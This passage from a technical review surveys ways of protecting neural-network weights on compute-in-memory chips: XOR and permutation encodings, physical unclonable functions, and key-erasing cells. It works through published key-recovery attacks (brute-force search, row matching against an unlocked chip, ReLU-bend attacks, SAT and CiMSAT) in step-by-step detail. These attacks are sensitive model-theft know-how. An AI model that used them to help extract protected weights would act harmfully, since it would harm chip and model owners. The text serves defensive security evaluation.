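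However, both teams' neural-network studies send the decrypted weights to a separate processor, so they demonstrate a fast secure memory rather than a crossbar that computes on encrypted weights. Xu and colleagues say their array could also compute on encrypted weights. The mechanism allows this if every cell in a row has the same key bit, because the chip can then apply each input to the correct transistor of every pair, and the columns add up the correct currents. If each cell had its own key bit, some currents in every sum would be wrong. The single-transistor design reads a voltage from a wire that the whole column shares, so it probably has to read one row at a time.

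Ovy and colleagues report that *IMCE*, by Shao, Fu and colleagues, extended the paired design to multiplication and addition on encrypted weights. They also describe RRAM versions that use pairs of cells with opposite conductances. One is a 16-kilobit, 40 nm CIM circuit from 2021, and another is a 28 nm circuit from 2024 that uses separate keys for the sign and size of each weight. *Recent Progresses of RRAM Compute-in-Memory Prototype Chips* also lists "input encoding for embedded security" among the features of two generations of 40 nm chips. These chips are stronger evidence than the ferroelectric arrays are that embedded encryption can work in memristor hardware, but building them does not show how well they resist a thief.

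*A ferroelectric-ionic-trapping transistor for low power and secure neuromorphic computing* describes a newer device that hides its stored state without a cipher. In the transistor's secure mode, its states become indistinguishable under certain read voltages. A thief who learned how to switch the transistor back to normal mode could presumably read it like any other cell.

### How the encodings compare with a standard cipher

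| Scheme | How it avoids decrypting the whole array | Accuracy without the key | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse encryption (Cai and colleagues) | Restores at most 30 weights per layer | Under 1% | Repeated writes to the same cells | Simulation |
| SNNGX (Wong and colleagues) | Decrypts after multiplying | 9–49% | 4.7% of chip area, no analog addition | Simulation |
| Signs and swaps (Rajendran and colleagues) | Transforms the inputs to match | 8–13% | Under 1% more power | Simulation |
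| SRA (Zhao and colleagues) | Selects the segments that form each weight | 10–78% | Four times the storage | Simulation |
| Transistor pair (Xu and colleagues) | Decrypts during the read | Not measured | Up to twice the core area | 28 bits measured |
| Single transistor (Ovy and colleagues) | Decrypts during the read | Not measured | No extra cells | 48 cells measured |

XOR is a perfectly secure cipher only if the key is random, as long as the data, and never used twice. TetraMem's MLX300 would need a 32-megabyte key, which would be as hard to store secretly as the network itself.

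Repeating a shorter key across the weights reveals relations between them. If the key 0110 encrypts both 1011 and 0010, the cells hold 1101 and 0100. The XOR of these is 1001, which is also the XOR of the two original values, because the key cancels out. The same happens if the maker loads an updated network under the old key and a thief reads the cells before and after the update.

A chip could use a standard cipher to generate a long key from a short one, which would make the XOR encoding about as strong as that cipher. It would then have to regenerate the key bits whenever it used the weights, or keep them in volatile memory. The hardware for this may not need much extra space. *A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* describes a chip that runs PRESENT, a standardised lightweight cipher, in the same kind of array it uses for matrix multiplication.

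Other researchers use established cryptographic methods. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) uses multi-party computation, which splits data into random-looking shares and computes on them. Such methods can come with a proof that a single share reveals nothing. This helps when the memory is untrusted and the main processor is safe, but a thief who takes the whole device may get all the shares.

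AES has no complete security proof either, but cryptographers have attacked it publicly for more than two decades and judge it by the best known attack. The papers on weight encodings mostly count possible keys or measure the network's accuracy when a thief uses the stored values unchanged. As with permutation, low accuracy in that test is poor evidence of security. Cai and colleagues' encrypted ResNet-101 is nearly always wrong, although the encryption changed only about 2,000 of its tens of millions of weights.

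## Recovering the key: search, matching and SAT attacks

Designers of permutation schemes usually defend them by citing the number of possible keys, which is N! for a layer with N channels. That number is a good measure of security only if a thief must guess the whole key at once and learns nothing from a wrong guess. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Readers can still solve it by hand because they can find one letter at a time and see words begin to form.

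Wong and colleagues calculated how much this matters for SNNGX, their scheme that flips the sign bits of a few weights. The first layer of the small image classifier LeNet has 150 weights, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ possible combinations of flipped signs. But if the owner flipped only five, a thief can try every set of up to five in about 600 million trials. That takes about a day at 6,900 trials a second, the rate they estimated for a larger network on one graphics card.

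### What the thief has besides the weights

A thief who has read the cells of a locked chip can try a key in software, but needs a way to tell whether it is right. The weights alone provide little evidence. The thief might run unlabelled images through the copy and look for keys that produce confident answers, or compare the weights with those of a published network.

Labelled data make a key much easier to check, because a better key should raise the copy's accuracy. The thief can use data from outside the owner's training set and, for digits or photographs, can label them by hand.

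The most useful aid to a thief is an oracle, an unlocked chip that gives the right answer for any input the thief chooses. Anyone who can buy the product can usually get one. Giving every chip its own key doesn't prevent this, because all the chips compute the same function when unlocked. A thief can read the cells of one chip and query another.

The table lists the published tests of the main defences and what a thief would need to carry them out.

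| Defence | Published test or estimate | What the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| DualSecure | Accuracy with partly correct keys, odds of guessing half the key | Weights and labelled data |
| TDPP | Guesses until part of the key visibly improves the copy | Weights and labelled data |
| SRA | Number of keys, accuracy with a few wrong key bits | Weights and labelled data |
| Sparse encryption, by Cai and colleagues | Search for altered weights by their gradients | Weights and labelled data |
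| SNNGX, by Wong and colleagues | Trying small sets of flipped bits | Weights and labelled data |
| WESCO | Accuracy of the stored weights, used unchanged | Weights only |
| Signs and swaps | Accuracy of the stored weights, used unchanged | Weights only |
| Keyed Permutor | Number of keys | Weights only |

The thief has no oracle in any of these tests. The SNNGX test is also hard to reconcile with the scheme's assumption that the thief has no training samples, because the thief needs some labelled examples to recognise a successful guess.

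### Searching with labelled data

A simple search for a permutation key starts with a random order, swaps two rows and keeps the swap if accuracy rises. A layer with 128 rows has 8,128 possible swaps. Testing each swap on 1,000 labelled images takes about 8 million runs of the network, or 20 minutes at the speed Wong and colleagues estimate. At that speed, 100 rounds would take less than a day and a half.

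The main difficulty is getting started, because a random order has only one row in the right place on average, and correcting one more may make no visible difference. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 10%, chance moves the result by about one percentage point, so the thief would miss smaller improvements. The thief can instead track the network's confidence in the correct class, which is a finer signal than the number of correct answers.

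Wong and colleagues found a similar obstacle in their gesture network. Restoring five of its 17 flipped bits made the copy partly usable, but no single bit had an outsized effect, so a thief learns little by restoring one at a time. When they encrypted the same layer again with 22 flipped bits, partial keys were much less useful. They also checked whether unusually large values would reveal the flipped weights, but found these weights spread among ordinary ones.

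These results make a crude search look difficult, but the thief can also try to recover the key by training it. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on HPNN, a 2020 scheme that reverses the signs of selected neurons' sums. The key bit is 1 for a reversed neuron and 0 for any other. The attack replaces each unknown bit with a number between −1 and +1, then adjusts only these numbers, keeping all the stolen weights fixed, until the copy's outputs match the correct ones. Finally, it rounds each number to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer.

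On a small digit classifier with 32 key bits, this attack recovered the entire key from 1,000 examples. With 128 key bits, it recovered 87.6% of the bits, and the copy's accuracy reached only 58.5%, compared with 98.1% for the original. On two larger networks, it recovered 55–59% of the bits, barely better than guessing. The examples came from an oracle, but a thief with enough labelled data could train the key in much the same way.

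An attacker can also retrain the stolen network's weights, but the published evidence favours the defender. Li and colleagues cite the original HPNN study, which found that repairing a network locked with a wrong key took more computation than training one from scratch. They also report that other approximate attacks, including a genetic search, reached only low accuracy.

HPNN's result may not apply to permutation. Its owner trains the network with the key already in place, so the weights adapt to the key, while a permutation scheme usually rearranges a network that has already been trained. If a maker shuffles the 128 input channels of one layer and leaves the rest of the network readable, a thief can keep every weight and train only a 128 × 128 matrix that mixes the channels back together. The matrix has 16,384 numbers to learn, while the network may have millions of weights. Permutation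 papers generally report the scrambled copy's accuracy before any such repair, so they don't show how many labelled images the repair would take.

### Matching rows to an unlocked chip's responses

If an oracle exposes one layer's output, the thief doesn't need to search for the key. Suppose the maker has swapped the rows of the two-row crossbar described earlier. The thief reads 20 and 80 µS in the first stored row and 50 and 10 µS in the second, but doesn't know which input belongs to which row.

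The thief applies 0.1 V to the first input of an unlocked chip and nothing to the second. The chip's key circuit sends the voltage to the correct row, and the columns deliver 5 and 1 µA. Dividing by 0.1 V gives 50 and 10 µS, which match the second stored row. The first input therefore belongs to the second row, and the second input to the first row.

A layer with N rows takes N − 1 such queries, because the last row follows by elimination. For 128 rows that means 127 queries, although there are about 10²¹⁵ possible orders.

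Precise outputs would reveal the weights directly, as described earlier. Matching is more useful when the outputs are noisy or coarse, because the thief only has to tell the stored rows apart. Two unrelated rows of 128 two-state cells differ in about 64 places. Even if noise corrupted 20 of the 128 readings, the correct row would be by far the closest match.

Permuting the columns too makes the matching harder but doesn't prevent it. The thief can ignore the order and look for a stored row that contains a 50 and a 10. Rows of two-state cells are harder to tell apart because many contain the same number of ones. The thief therefore also has to compare how the rows overlap. If the key reverses the signs of a whole row, as in the scheme for binary networks, the response is the negative of a stored row, which is just as easy to recognise.

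### When only the final output is visible

If a chip keeps its layers' outputs inside the package, the thief has to work through the rest of the network, where other keys may be unknown too. The complete attack by Li and colleagues does this for HPNN, starting at the first hidden layer. Their attacker knows the architecture and all the weights and sees the unlocked network's final scores, but cannot read the key.

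The attack uses the bend in ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. If the two columns of the small crossbar form a differential pair, the neuron has weights of +40 and −60 µS. Its sum is zero when the inputs are 0.15 and 0.1 V, whether or not the key reverses the sign. The thief can therefore find the bend from the stolen weights alone.

The thief then raises the first input to 0.16 V on the unlocked chip. Without a sign reversal, the sum becomes +0.4 µA, the neuron switches on, and the final scores usually change. With a reversal, the sum becomes −0.4 µA and ReLU sets it to zero, so the scores stay the same. Whether raising or lowering the input changes the scores therefore reveals the key bit.

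In a wider layer, the thief has to change the inputs in a way that alters the sum of only one neuron in that layer. This is impossible for some neurons, for example when an earlier layer is narrower than the current one. Li and colleagues find those neurons' key bits by training, as described above, and then check the whole layer. With the correct key, the copy predicts where the next layer's neurons switch on, and the unlocked network's output should bend at those points. If too few bends appear, the attack flips the least certain bits and checks again. Once a layer passes the check, the thief can calculate its outputs and move on to the next.

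The attack recovered every key bit in all 12 experiments. The table gives the results for the longest key tried on each network.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers (MNIST) | 128 | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 128 | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 196 | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer (CIFAR-10) | 196 | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1.9 hours |

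For the smallest network, the attack used 252 queries with a 64-bit key and 444 with a 128-bit key. Each extra bit therefore added only three queries, even though it doubled the number of possible keys. In the two largest networks, wrong keys hardly reduced accuracy, so a thief who only wanted a working copy would not have needed the right key.

Li and colleagues argue that the method extends to locks that change individual weights or use operations other than sign reversal. They did not test permutation, but the same kind of bend would reveal information about the row order. In the small example, the neuron switches on when the first input is more than 1.5 times the second. A copy with the rows in the wrong order would put the bend where the first input is two-thirds of the second. The thief can check which position matches the unlocked chip without knowing the keys of later layers.

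Like the methods for calculating weights from a network's final outputs, the attack would be harder on a real CIM chip, because it depends on very small changes in the scores.

### The SAT attack on locked circuits

The best-known oracle attack comes from logic locking, a way to protect digital circuits. *EPIC*, a 2008 paper by Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, introduced logic locking, according to *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*. A chip designer has to send the complete circuit to a foundry, which could secretly make and sell extra chips. To prevent this, the designer adds gates that make the circuit work correctly only with a secret key, and loads the key after manufacture.

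Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed how to recover such keys with a satisfiability (SAT) solver. This is a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. It can reject huge groups of combinations at once when they all break the same condition. The attacker needs the locked circuit's layout and an unlocked chip, and proceeds as follows:

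1. Describe two copies of the circuit as logical formulas, with the same input but different unknown keys.
2. Ask the solver for an input and two keys that make the copies' outputs differ.
3. Apply that input to the unlocked chip and record the correct output.
4. Add this input and output as a condition that both keys must meet.
5. Repeat until the solver can find no input on which two remaining keys disagree.

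More than one key may remain, but each makes the circuit behave correctly, so the attacker can use any of them.

The small crossbar has only two possible row orders. Suppose the unlocked chip reveals only which column has the larger current. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V, the correct order would give 12 µA in column A and 10 µA in column B, while the wrong order would give 9 and 17 µA. The solver finds these inputs, for which the two orders put the larger current in different columns. The chip reports column A, so the thief can rule out the wrong order without seeing any currents.

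In a larger circuit, one answer can eliminate an enormous number of keys. In the worst case, though, an answer with two possible values at best halves the number that remain, so finding the correct order of 128 rows among roughly 2⁷¹⁶ possibilities takes at least 716 answers. If each answer is one of ten labels, the minimum is 216. An attack may need many more queries, but the solver's running time is usually the bigger problem, because every query adds another copy of the circuit to the formula.

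*A Neural Network-based SAT-Resilient Obfuscation Towards Enhanced Logic Locking* (2022) reports that the SAT attack broke six leading locking schemes and could do so within seconds. Designers responded with locks in which each query eliminates only one wrong key. This makes the attack very slow, but it also means that a wrong key gives wrong outputs for very few inputs. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) criticises these locks for this weakness and lists four attacks that get around them. They would be a particularly poor choice for a neural network, because a stolen classifier that is wrong on only a handful of inputs is almost as good as the original.

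Another response is to lock the routing of signals through a block of switches, much as TDPP does with its Benes networks. *UNTANGLE* (2021) explains that solvers struggle with such blocks because many keys produce the same connections. It finds routing obfuscation insufficient, however, because an attacker can remove these duplicates by describing the block more simply. For TDPP, a thief could have the solver search for the row order instead of the individual switch settings.

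*Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces* (Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2021) describes the field as a decade-long "cat-and-mouse game". This history is useful to designers of CIM defences because new attacks later broke locks that had survived the known ones.

### Why analog arithmetic needs a modified attack

The standard SAT attack doesn't fit a crossbar well, because the crossbar's currents are continuous and slightly unpredictable. The attacker has to express them in Boolean logic, for example by treating each column as a digital adder and the ADC as a rounding step. *Hybrid Protection of Digital FIR Filters* (2023) notes that SAT attacks generally struggle with multipliers. A bit-serial crossbar with two-state cells is easier to attack in this respect, because each cell multiplies one bit by another, which is equivalent to a single AND gate.

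Errors are more troublesome because the standard attack discards every key that disagrees with the oracle, so one faulty reading can eliminate the correct key. *Spin-Orbit Torque Devices for Hardware Security* (2019) measured this on two digital test circuits in which half the gates gave a wrong result 1% of the time. The standard attack succeeded in only 4.3% and 0.5% of 10,000 runs. An attack adapted to random errors did better, reducing the share of wrong output bits in the recovered design from 11.5% to 7.5% on the first circuit.

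To allow for analog errors, the attacker can discard a key only when its prediction is further from the reading than any plausible error. Suppose readings from the small crossbar can be off by up to 4 µA. With the usual inputs, the two orders predict 10 and 17 µA in column B, so a reading of 14 µA would fit both. With 0.2 V on the first input alone, they predict 2 and 16 µA, and no reading can be within 4 µA of both. The solver therefore has to look for inputs that make the keys' predictions differ widely. Some wrong keys may never differ enough from the correct key to be ruled out, but their predictions are nearly right.

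Sanabria-Borbón, Abuellil and colleagues extended solver-based attacks to analog circuits by using a solver that handles numbers, such as currents and amplification, as well as true-or-false values. They demonstrated the attack on five locks for purely analog circuits and three for circuits that mix analog and digital parts. A lock that rules out the ordinary SAT attack may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who builds a better model of the circuit. *A TRAP for SAT* discusses the same modelling problem for chips programmed transistor by transistor, where the solver's logic gates don't correspond directly to the circuit.

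### CiMSAT

CiMSAT, presented at the security conference CCS in 2024, applies this approach to CIM defences. According to a survey by Sorrentino and colleagues, it approximates how the memory stores data, then runs a SAT attack that tolerates the errors of mixed analog and digital computation. CiMSAT tested 176 configurations of 14 obfuscation techniques.

CiMSAT recovered 90% of the 176 configurations within 1,000 seconds and 98% within roughly a day. With the recovered keys, the stolen networks regained high accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that a fixed key alone does not adequately protect the stored weights.

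This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who judged a SAT attack on a whole locked network computationally infeasible. They considered deep ReLU networks with real-valued weights, which do not translate into true-or-false formulas. A CIM array uses a few bits per weight and input, so it probably suits a solver much better. Li and colleagues also suggested moving the key bits into an accelerator's computing units, where they would affect one another and the output more strongly. CIM obfuscation does something similar, and CiMSAT's results suggest that this is not enough by itself.

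The results are strong evidence against relying on key counts, but they apply to a thief who has both the stored weights and a working chip. They don't show that someone with only a switched-off, locked chip can find the key in 17 minutes. The solver has to model only one array if the thief can query that array directly. The formula becomes far larger if only the final label is visible, because the solver then has to model every layer in between.

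### Changing the key

*Defense-in-Depth* suggests protecting locked circuits by repeatedly changing the key, each time before a SAT attack can finish. To keep ahead of a 1,000-second attack, a CIM chip would need a new key at least 86 times a day. With permutation, each new key would mean rewriting the memristors in a new order. Cells that survive a million writes could last about 32 years at this rate, so wear is not necessarily an obstacle.

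Changing the key does not protect weights the thief has already copied. If the thief reads the cells on Monday and the chip changes its key on Tuesday, the unlocked chip still gives the same correct answers. The thief can compare those answers with Monday's copy and recover Monday's key, the only key needed to use the stolen weights. Changing the key helps only if the thief hasn't yet read a complete, consistent set of weights, or if the chip's answers change as well.

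Restricting the oracle's output, for example to a label alone, is more promising than limiting the number of queries. The attack on the small digit network needed only 444 queries, which a user might easily make in a day.

### Tests of newer schemes

Papers on schemes published since CiMSAT still usually offer key counts and the accuracy of scrambled copies as evidence of security. Rahman and Burleson give a key count for their 2025 Keyed Permutor, but the number of keys would offer little protection if a thief had an oracle that exposed the layer's output. The thief would only have to match each row to one of three possible positions. Rajendran and colleagues, also in 2025, report the accuracy of their binary networks without the key. Their scheme changes the signs of columns, which closely resembles HPNN's lock, but the published attack on HPNN would need adapting because binary neurons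 do not use ReLU.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger hardware evidence in *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning models*. They implemented their scheme, RePACK, on a 40 nm RRAM compute chip, where a PUF helps encode the stored data. They express its security as an "enumeration complexity" of 5.77 × 10⁷⁵ for a 128-column array.

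That is about 2²⁵², close to the number of keys in the strongest version of AES. But AES has also withstood attackers who can choose the data and see the encrypted results. A thief with RePACK's stored weights and an unlocked chip would have a comparable advantage. The 2²⁵² figure does not measure how well RePACK would withstand such an attack.

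## Keeping the key on the chip, and reconfiguring the chip

A thief who can read a chip's weights from its non-volatile cells can also read a key stored in the same kind of cell, without having to search for it. Encrypting the key doesn't help, because the chip would have to store a second key to decrypt it. Designers therefore try to avoid keeping the key in non-volatile memory. The chip can receive the key each time it starts, derive it from manufacturing variation, or hold it in cells that lose it when an attack begins.

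DualSecure, the scheme that shuffles a layer's input channels, takes the first approach and keeps the shuffle order in SRAM. Huang and colleagues chose SRAM partly because the chip has to rewrite the order every time it starts, which takes much less time and power in SRAM than in non-volatile cells. The chip downloads only 896 bits for the whole order, since seven bits identify each of the 128 channels.

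Making sure that only the right chip gets the key is harder. A server can refuse a chip that its owner has reported stolen, but the chip must store a secret of its own to prove its identity. The product also can't start without a connection to the server.

### Turning manufacturing variation into a key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) receives an input, called a challenge, and returns a response that depends on the chip's own manufacturing variation.

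Suppose a maker programs all four cells of the two-row crossbar described earlier to 50 µS, but the cells in columns A and B end up at 51 and 49 µS in row 1 and at 48 and 51 µS in row 2. The challenge selects the rows that receive 0.1 V, and the response is 1 if column A delivers more current than column B. Row 1 alone gives 1, because 5.1 µA is more than 4.9 µA, and row 2 alone gives 0. Another chip would have different errors and therefore different responses. With both rows on, the columns deliver 9.9 and 10.0 µA, close enough that noise could change the response between readings.

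A weak PUF has only a few responses and is mainly useful for generating keys. A strong PUF has so many possible challenges that an attacker can't record all the responses. A server can store some of a strong PUF's challenge-response pairs and use them later to check the chip's identity.

One of the best-known memristor PUFs came from UC Santa Barbara in 2018. The university's *An Ionic Black Box* presents it as a way to stop criminals from cloning connected gadgets, so it was not designed to protect neural networks. *Highly-Secure Physically Unclonable Cryptographic Primitives Using Nonlinear Conductance and Analog State Tuning* (Nili, Adam and colleagues, 2016) describes the fabricated device, which stacks two layers of 10 × 10 memristors. Each challenge selects five of 20 lines to drive and two of 10 lines whose currents the circuit compares. This gives 697,680 possible challenges, which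 matches the team's figure of about 697,000.

To be unclonable, this device relies on how each cell's current rises with voltage. Differences in conductance alone would not be enough, because the team could tune its cells to within about 1%, and a thief could do the same to a copy. Two cells that pass the same current at 0.2 V may pass different currents at 0.6 V, and write-verify at one voltage does not correct this. When the team repeated the challenges at 0.6 V, on average 44.8% of the response bits differed from those at 0.2 V.

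Researchers judge a PUF mainly by its uniqueness and reliability. Uniqueness is the share of response bits that differ between two chips given the same challenges, ideally 50%. Nili and colleagues measured close to 50%, but by reprogramming one array several times rather than comparing separate chips. Reliability depends on how often a chip's own responses change. The lowest error rate was about 1.5% over 30 days, with the supply voltage varying by ±20%. At higher temperatures, the error rate was 5.9% at 0.6 V and 16.4% at 0.2 V.

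The owner can also give the array a new set of responses. Nili and colleagues did this with 10-microsecond pulses of random strength, too weak to switch the cells fully. At 0.6 V, about half of the response bits changed.

Some memristor PUFs bring back the original storage problem because they use random switching to set each cell to 0 or 1 and then treat the stored pattern as the key. *A Highly Reliable Dual-Mode RRAM PUF With Key Concealment Scheme* reports that most earlier designs store PUF keys directly in RRAM, which makes them more vulnerable to attack. Its own design derives the key from which cells switch first when the chip drives them at the same time. The chip can reproduce the result, so it can conceal the key between uses. *Tunable stochastic memristors for energy-efficient encryption and computing* (2024) lists such concealment and the ability to generate new keys as critical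 requirements for modern PUFs.

### Making the key repeatable

An error rate of 1.5% is low enough for checking a chip's identity, because the server can accept a response with a few wrong bits. It is too high for a key, because every bit of a key must be correct. If errors are independent, a 128-bit response has no errors only about 14% of the time.

The usual remedy is helper data, which *A PUF-Based Key Storage Scheme Using Fuzzy Vault* (Yang, Chen and Cao, 2023) describes as a way to turn noisy responses into a reproducible key. (The paper's own scheme uses an error-tolerant method to store the secret directly.) In the simplest version, the maker spreads each key bit over several response bits. For example, the maker writes a key bit of 1 as 111, XORs it with the PUF's response of 101, and stores the result, 010, as helper data. If the PUF later returns 100, with one error, the chip XORs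 it with 010 to get 110. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the correct key bit.

A thief who reads the helper data, 010, learns that the response was either 101 or 010, but not which. This is safe if ones and zeros are equally likely. If the PUF produces more ones than zeros, 101 is the better guess, and the helper data reveal part of the key.

The number of response bits needed depends on the worst conditions in which the product must work. With an error rate of 1.5% and five response bits per key bit, a 128-bit key would fail about once in 240 starts. At the 5.9% error rate that Nili and colleagues measured at higher temperatures, it would fail about once in five starts. Using nine response bits per key bit would reduce the failure rate to about 1%, but would require 1,152 response bits.

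Other PUFs have lower error rates. *Halide perovskite memristors as flexible and reconfigurable physical unclonable functions* (2021) reports an error rate under 1% as temperature and read voltage changed, measured on a fabricated one-kilobit array. *Experimental Realization of Physical Unclonable Function Chip* (2025) reports no errors at 375 K (about 102 °C) on a magnetic-memory chip. Ageing is harder to test than heat. In 2018, UC Santa Barbara's team was still studying whether its device would drift over time. A drifting PUF could eventually lock the rightful owner out of a working product.

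### One array for the key and the network

A memristor chip already has an array of slightly different cells, so it may not need a separate PUF. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) uses one crossbar in turn as a random number generator, a PUF and a neural network.

To lock a network, the maker applies a voltage pulse that switches each cell with 50% probability. The maker then applies a challenge to the rows, collects one response bit per column as the key, and encrypts the weights with it. The user receives the encrypted weights and the challenge. The user's chip applies the 50% pulse again, uses the challenge to regenerate the key, and decrypts the weights. It then writes the decrypted weights into the same crossbar, overwriting the random pattern.

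Singh and colleagues report a reliability of 100% and a uniqueness of 47.78%. But the procedure seems contradictory, because a good random number generator gives a new pattern after each pulse, while regenerating the key requires the old one. If the pulse reliably restores the old pattern, the array is a useful PUF but a poor source of random numbers.

A more serious problem for weight protection is that the decrypted weights are stored in non-volatile cells, so a thief who takes the chip after it has started up can read them. The scheme does protect the weights during delivery, because an intercepted file is encrypted and useless to the thief. Erasing the weights after each use would stop a thief from reading them off the chip, but rewriting the whole crossbar every time would wear out the cells.

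In *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape*, Park and Kim (2026) avoid the conflict between randomness and repeatability by using two different physical effects. They fabricated a 32 × 32 memristor crossbar and heated it to 250 °C, after which all 1,024 cells worked. The PUF responses come from fixed differences between the cells' high-resistance states, while the random numbers come from random jumps in current that occur as defects capture and release electrons. The array also encrypts data by matrix multiplication, but Park and Kim did not use it to protect a neural network.

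A few fabricated chips, including RePACK, come closer to the complete idea. Sorrentino and colleagues list a 32-kilobit RRAM compute chip that its makers tested as a PUF and a random number generator, and also on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes.

Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, use no key. They weakly erase one layer of a network on commercial flash memory, which leaves an unprogrammed pattern of conductances unique to the chip, and train the network with that layer in place. A thief who copies the trainable weights to another chip lacks that layer, just as a thief who copies weights fitted to one chip's ADC errors lacks those errors. A thief who can measure the layer accurately could still reproduce it in software.

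### IMCE: challenges in place of keys

IMCE, the ferroelectric design by Shao and colleagues, uses one type of array for both a strong PUF and encrypted computing. It addresses a weakness in earlier XOR schemes, in which an eavesdropper could intercept the key sent from the server to the chip. Shao and colleagues evaluated the design in simulation.

The PUF array stores a random bit in each cell as a pair of transistors with opposite states. A challenge consists of a string of bits and a choice of two columns. The array compares the string with the bits stored in every column, and the more bits differ, the more current the column delivers. The response depends on which of the two chosen columns delivers more current. With 32 cells per column and 32 columns, there are 2³² × 496, or about two trillion, possible challenges.

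In a trusted place, the server records many challenge-response pairs. After the device ships, the protocol works as follows:

1. The server sends a few recorded challenges and checks the responses to identify the device.
2. It encrypts the weights with other recorded responses and sends the encrypted weights, which the device stores.
3. When the device needs to run the network, the server sends the challenges that belong to those responses.
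4. The PUF turns the challenges into the key, and the array decrypts the weights while it multiplies.

All the weights in a row share one key bit, so 128 challenges unlock an array with 128 rows. An eavesdropper sees the challenges and the encrypted weights but not the key.

This protocol is safe only if the eavesdropper cannot predict the PUF's responses. Machine learning is the main threat, because identity checks reveal challenge-response pairs. Hussein Nili, who led the UC Santa Barbara work, said that an attacker who sees 10,000 or 20,000 of two million outputs might train a model that copies the system.

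Shao and colleagues tried eight standard learning methods on their PUF, IMCE, and each correctly predicted about 50% of the responses, no better than guessing. They then wrote a stronger attack that takes the circuit into account. It starts with a guess at the hidden variation in the cells, changes one value at a time and generally keeps the changes that improve its predictions. This attack was more than 85% accurate on simulated RRAM PUFs, including one based on UC Santa Barbara's device, and on a well-known conventional PUF. On IMCE, it was still only about 50% accurate.

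Shao and colleagues attribute this to the XOR in every cell, which they call nonlinear. However, XOR with a fixed stored bit either keeps a challenge bit or flips it. If Cᵢ is a challenge bit and aᵢ and bᵢ are the bits stored at that position in the two selected columns, the difference between the columns' mismatch counts is:

D = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(1 − 2Cᵢ)

Positions where the columns hold the same bit cancel out, and each of the others adds or subtracts one. If the columns hold 101 and 001, for example, only the first challenge bit affects the response. For any pair of columns, the response is therefore a weighted vote, which a linear classifier can learn. With 32 unknown values, several hundred examples per pair should be enough for a good model. The standard methods may have failed to learn this because the selected columns changed from one challenge to the next. An attacker who sorted the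 examples by column pair would probably predict responses with much better than 50% accuracy.

A thief with the device may be able to get the key without modeling the PUF. The identity check requires the chip to return responses to outside challenges, so a thief who has recorded the server's challenges could try sending them as an identity check and reading the key from the responses. The designer could prevent this by designing the chip not to output those responses.

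The PUF's random bits also remain in non-volatile cells. Shao and colleagues allow the maker to load these bits from an external random number generator instead of relying on manufacturing variation. A thief who can read the encrypted weights can probably read these bits too, and then calculate any PUF response.

To test the encryption itself, the team used MobileNet V3, a small image classifier with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Encrypting any one of five layers cut accuracy to below 10%, and a key with fewer than 95% of its bits correct gave less than 30% accuracy. The correct key restored accuracy to almost its original level. As with the earlier schemes, these results don't show how hard the key is to find.

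*Leveraging Ferroelectric Stochasticity and In-Memory Computing* (2022), a forerunner of IMCE, uses a reconfigurable ferroelectric PUF to corrupt stored weights. *PUFiM* describes a later design that also combines a strong PUF with encrypted computing, and criticises the substantial overhead of storing every encrypted bit with its opposite.

### Reordering the significance of bits

Parrini, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference*, use a ferroelectric PUF in a simpler way. They rearrange the bits of each weight before loading the weights into the crossbar. The chip corrects the order after the columns have added their currents, so the analog computation doesn't change.

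For example, the weight of 180 described earlier has the base-4 digits 2, 3, 1 and 0, and the chip normally multiplies the four column sums by 64, 16, 4 and 1. If the maker stores the digits as 3, 0, 2 and 1, a thief who assumes the normal order reads 201. The rightful chip multiplies the sums by 16, 1, 64 and 4, which again gives 180. Multiplying by a power of two shifts a binary number to the left, so shift registers can do it with little hardware, and the PUF sets how far they shift.

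Parrini and colleagues report that the design withstood every attack they tested and added less than 3% to the area. They also studied the tradeoff between area and security. Eight one-bit columns have only 40,320 possible orders, so if the whole network used the same order, a thief with labelled data could try them all. Using separate orders for different parts of the network increases the number of combinations but requires more key bits and control circuits.

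The weights may also reveal the order of the columns. Trained weights tend to be small, and in the usual binary format for signed numbers, the top bits of a small number are all the same. For example, 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101. Columns of high bits would therefore look alike, while columns of low bits would look almost random. A thief could use this difference to sort the columns by significance unless the maker disguised it.

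### Cells that lose the key under attack

A key from a server or a PUF must stay in working memory while the chip uses it, and a thief may try to read it there. Ordinary dynamic memory can hold data for seconds without power, and cooling extends this time. In *SuperVAULT*, Rangarajan, Knechtel and colleagues (2021) propose keeping the key in superparamagnetic cells. Heat flips these cells at random, so their retention time is only 10 to 20 nanoseconds. In their example, one row of superparamagnetic cells in a 128 × 128 magnetic memory holds a 128-bit AES key, and the other cells are ordinary.

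The chip keeps refreshing the key as long as a sensor detects no tampering. The sensor can be a mesh of wires that sits above the memory and carries a changing signal. If a probe disturbs the mesh and alters the signal, the chip stops refreshing the key, which then decays on its own.

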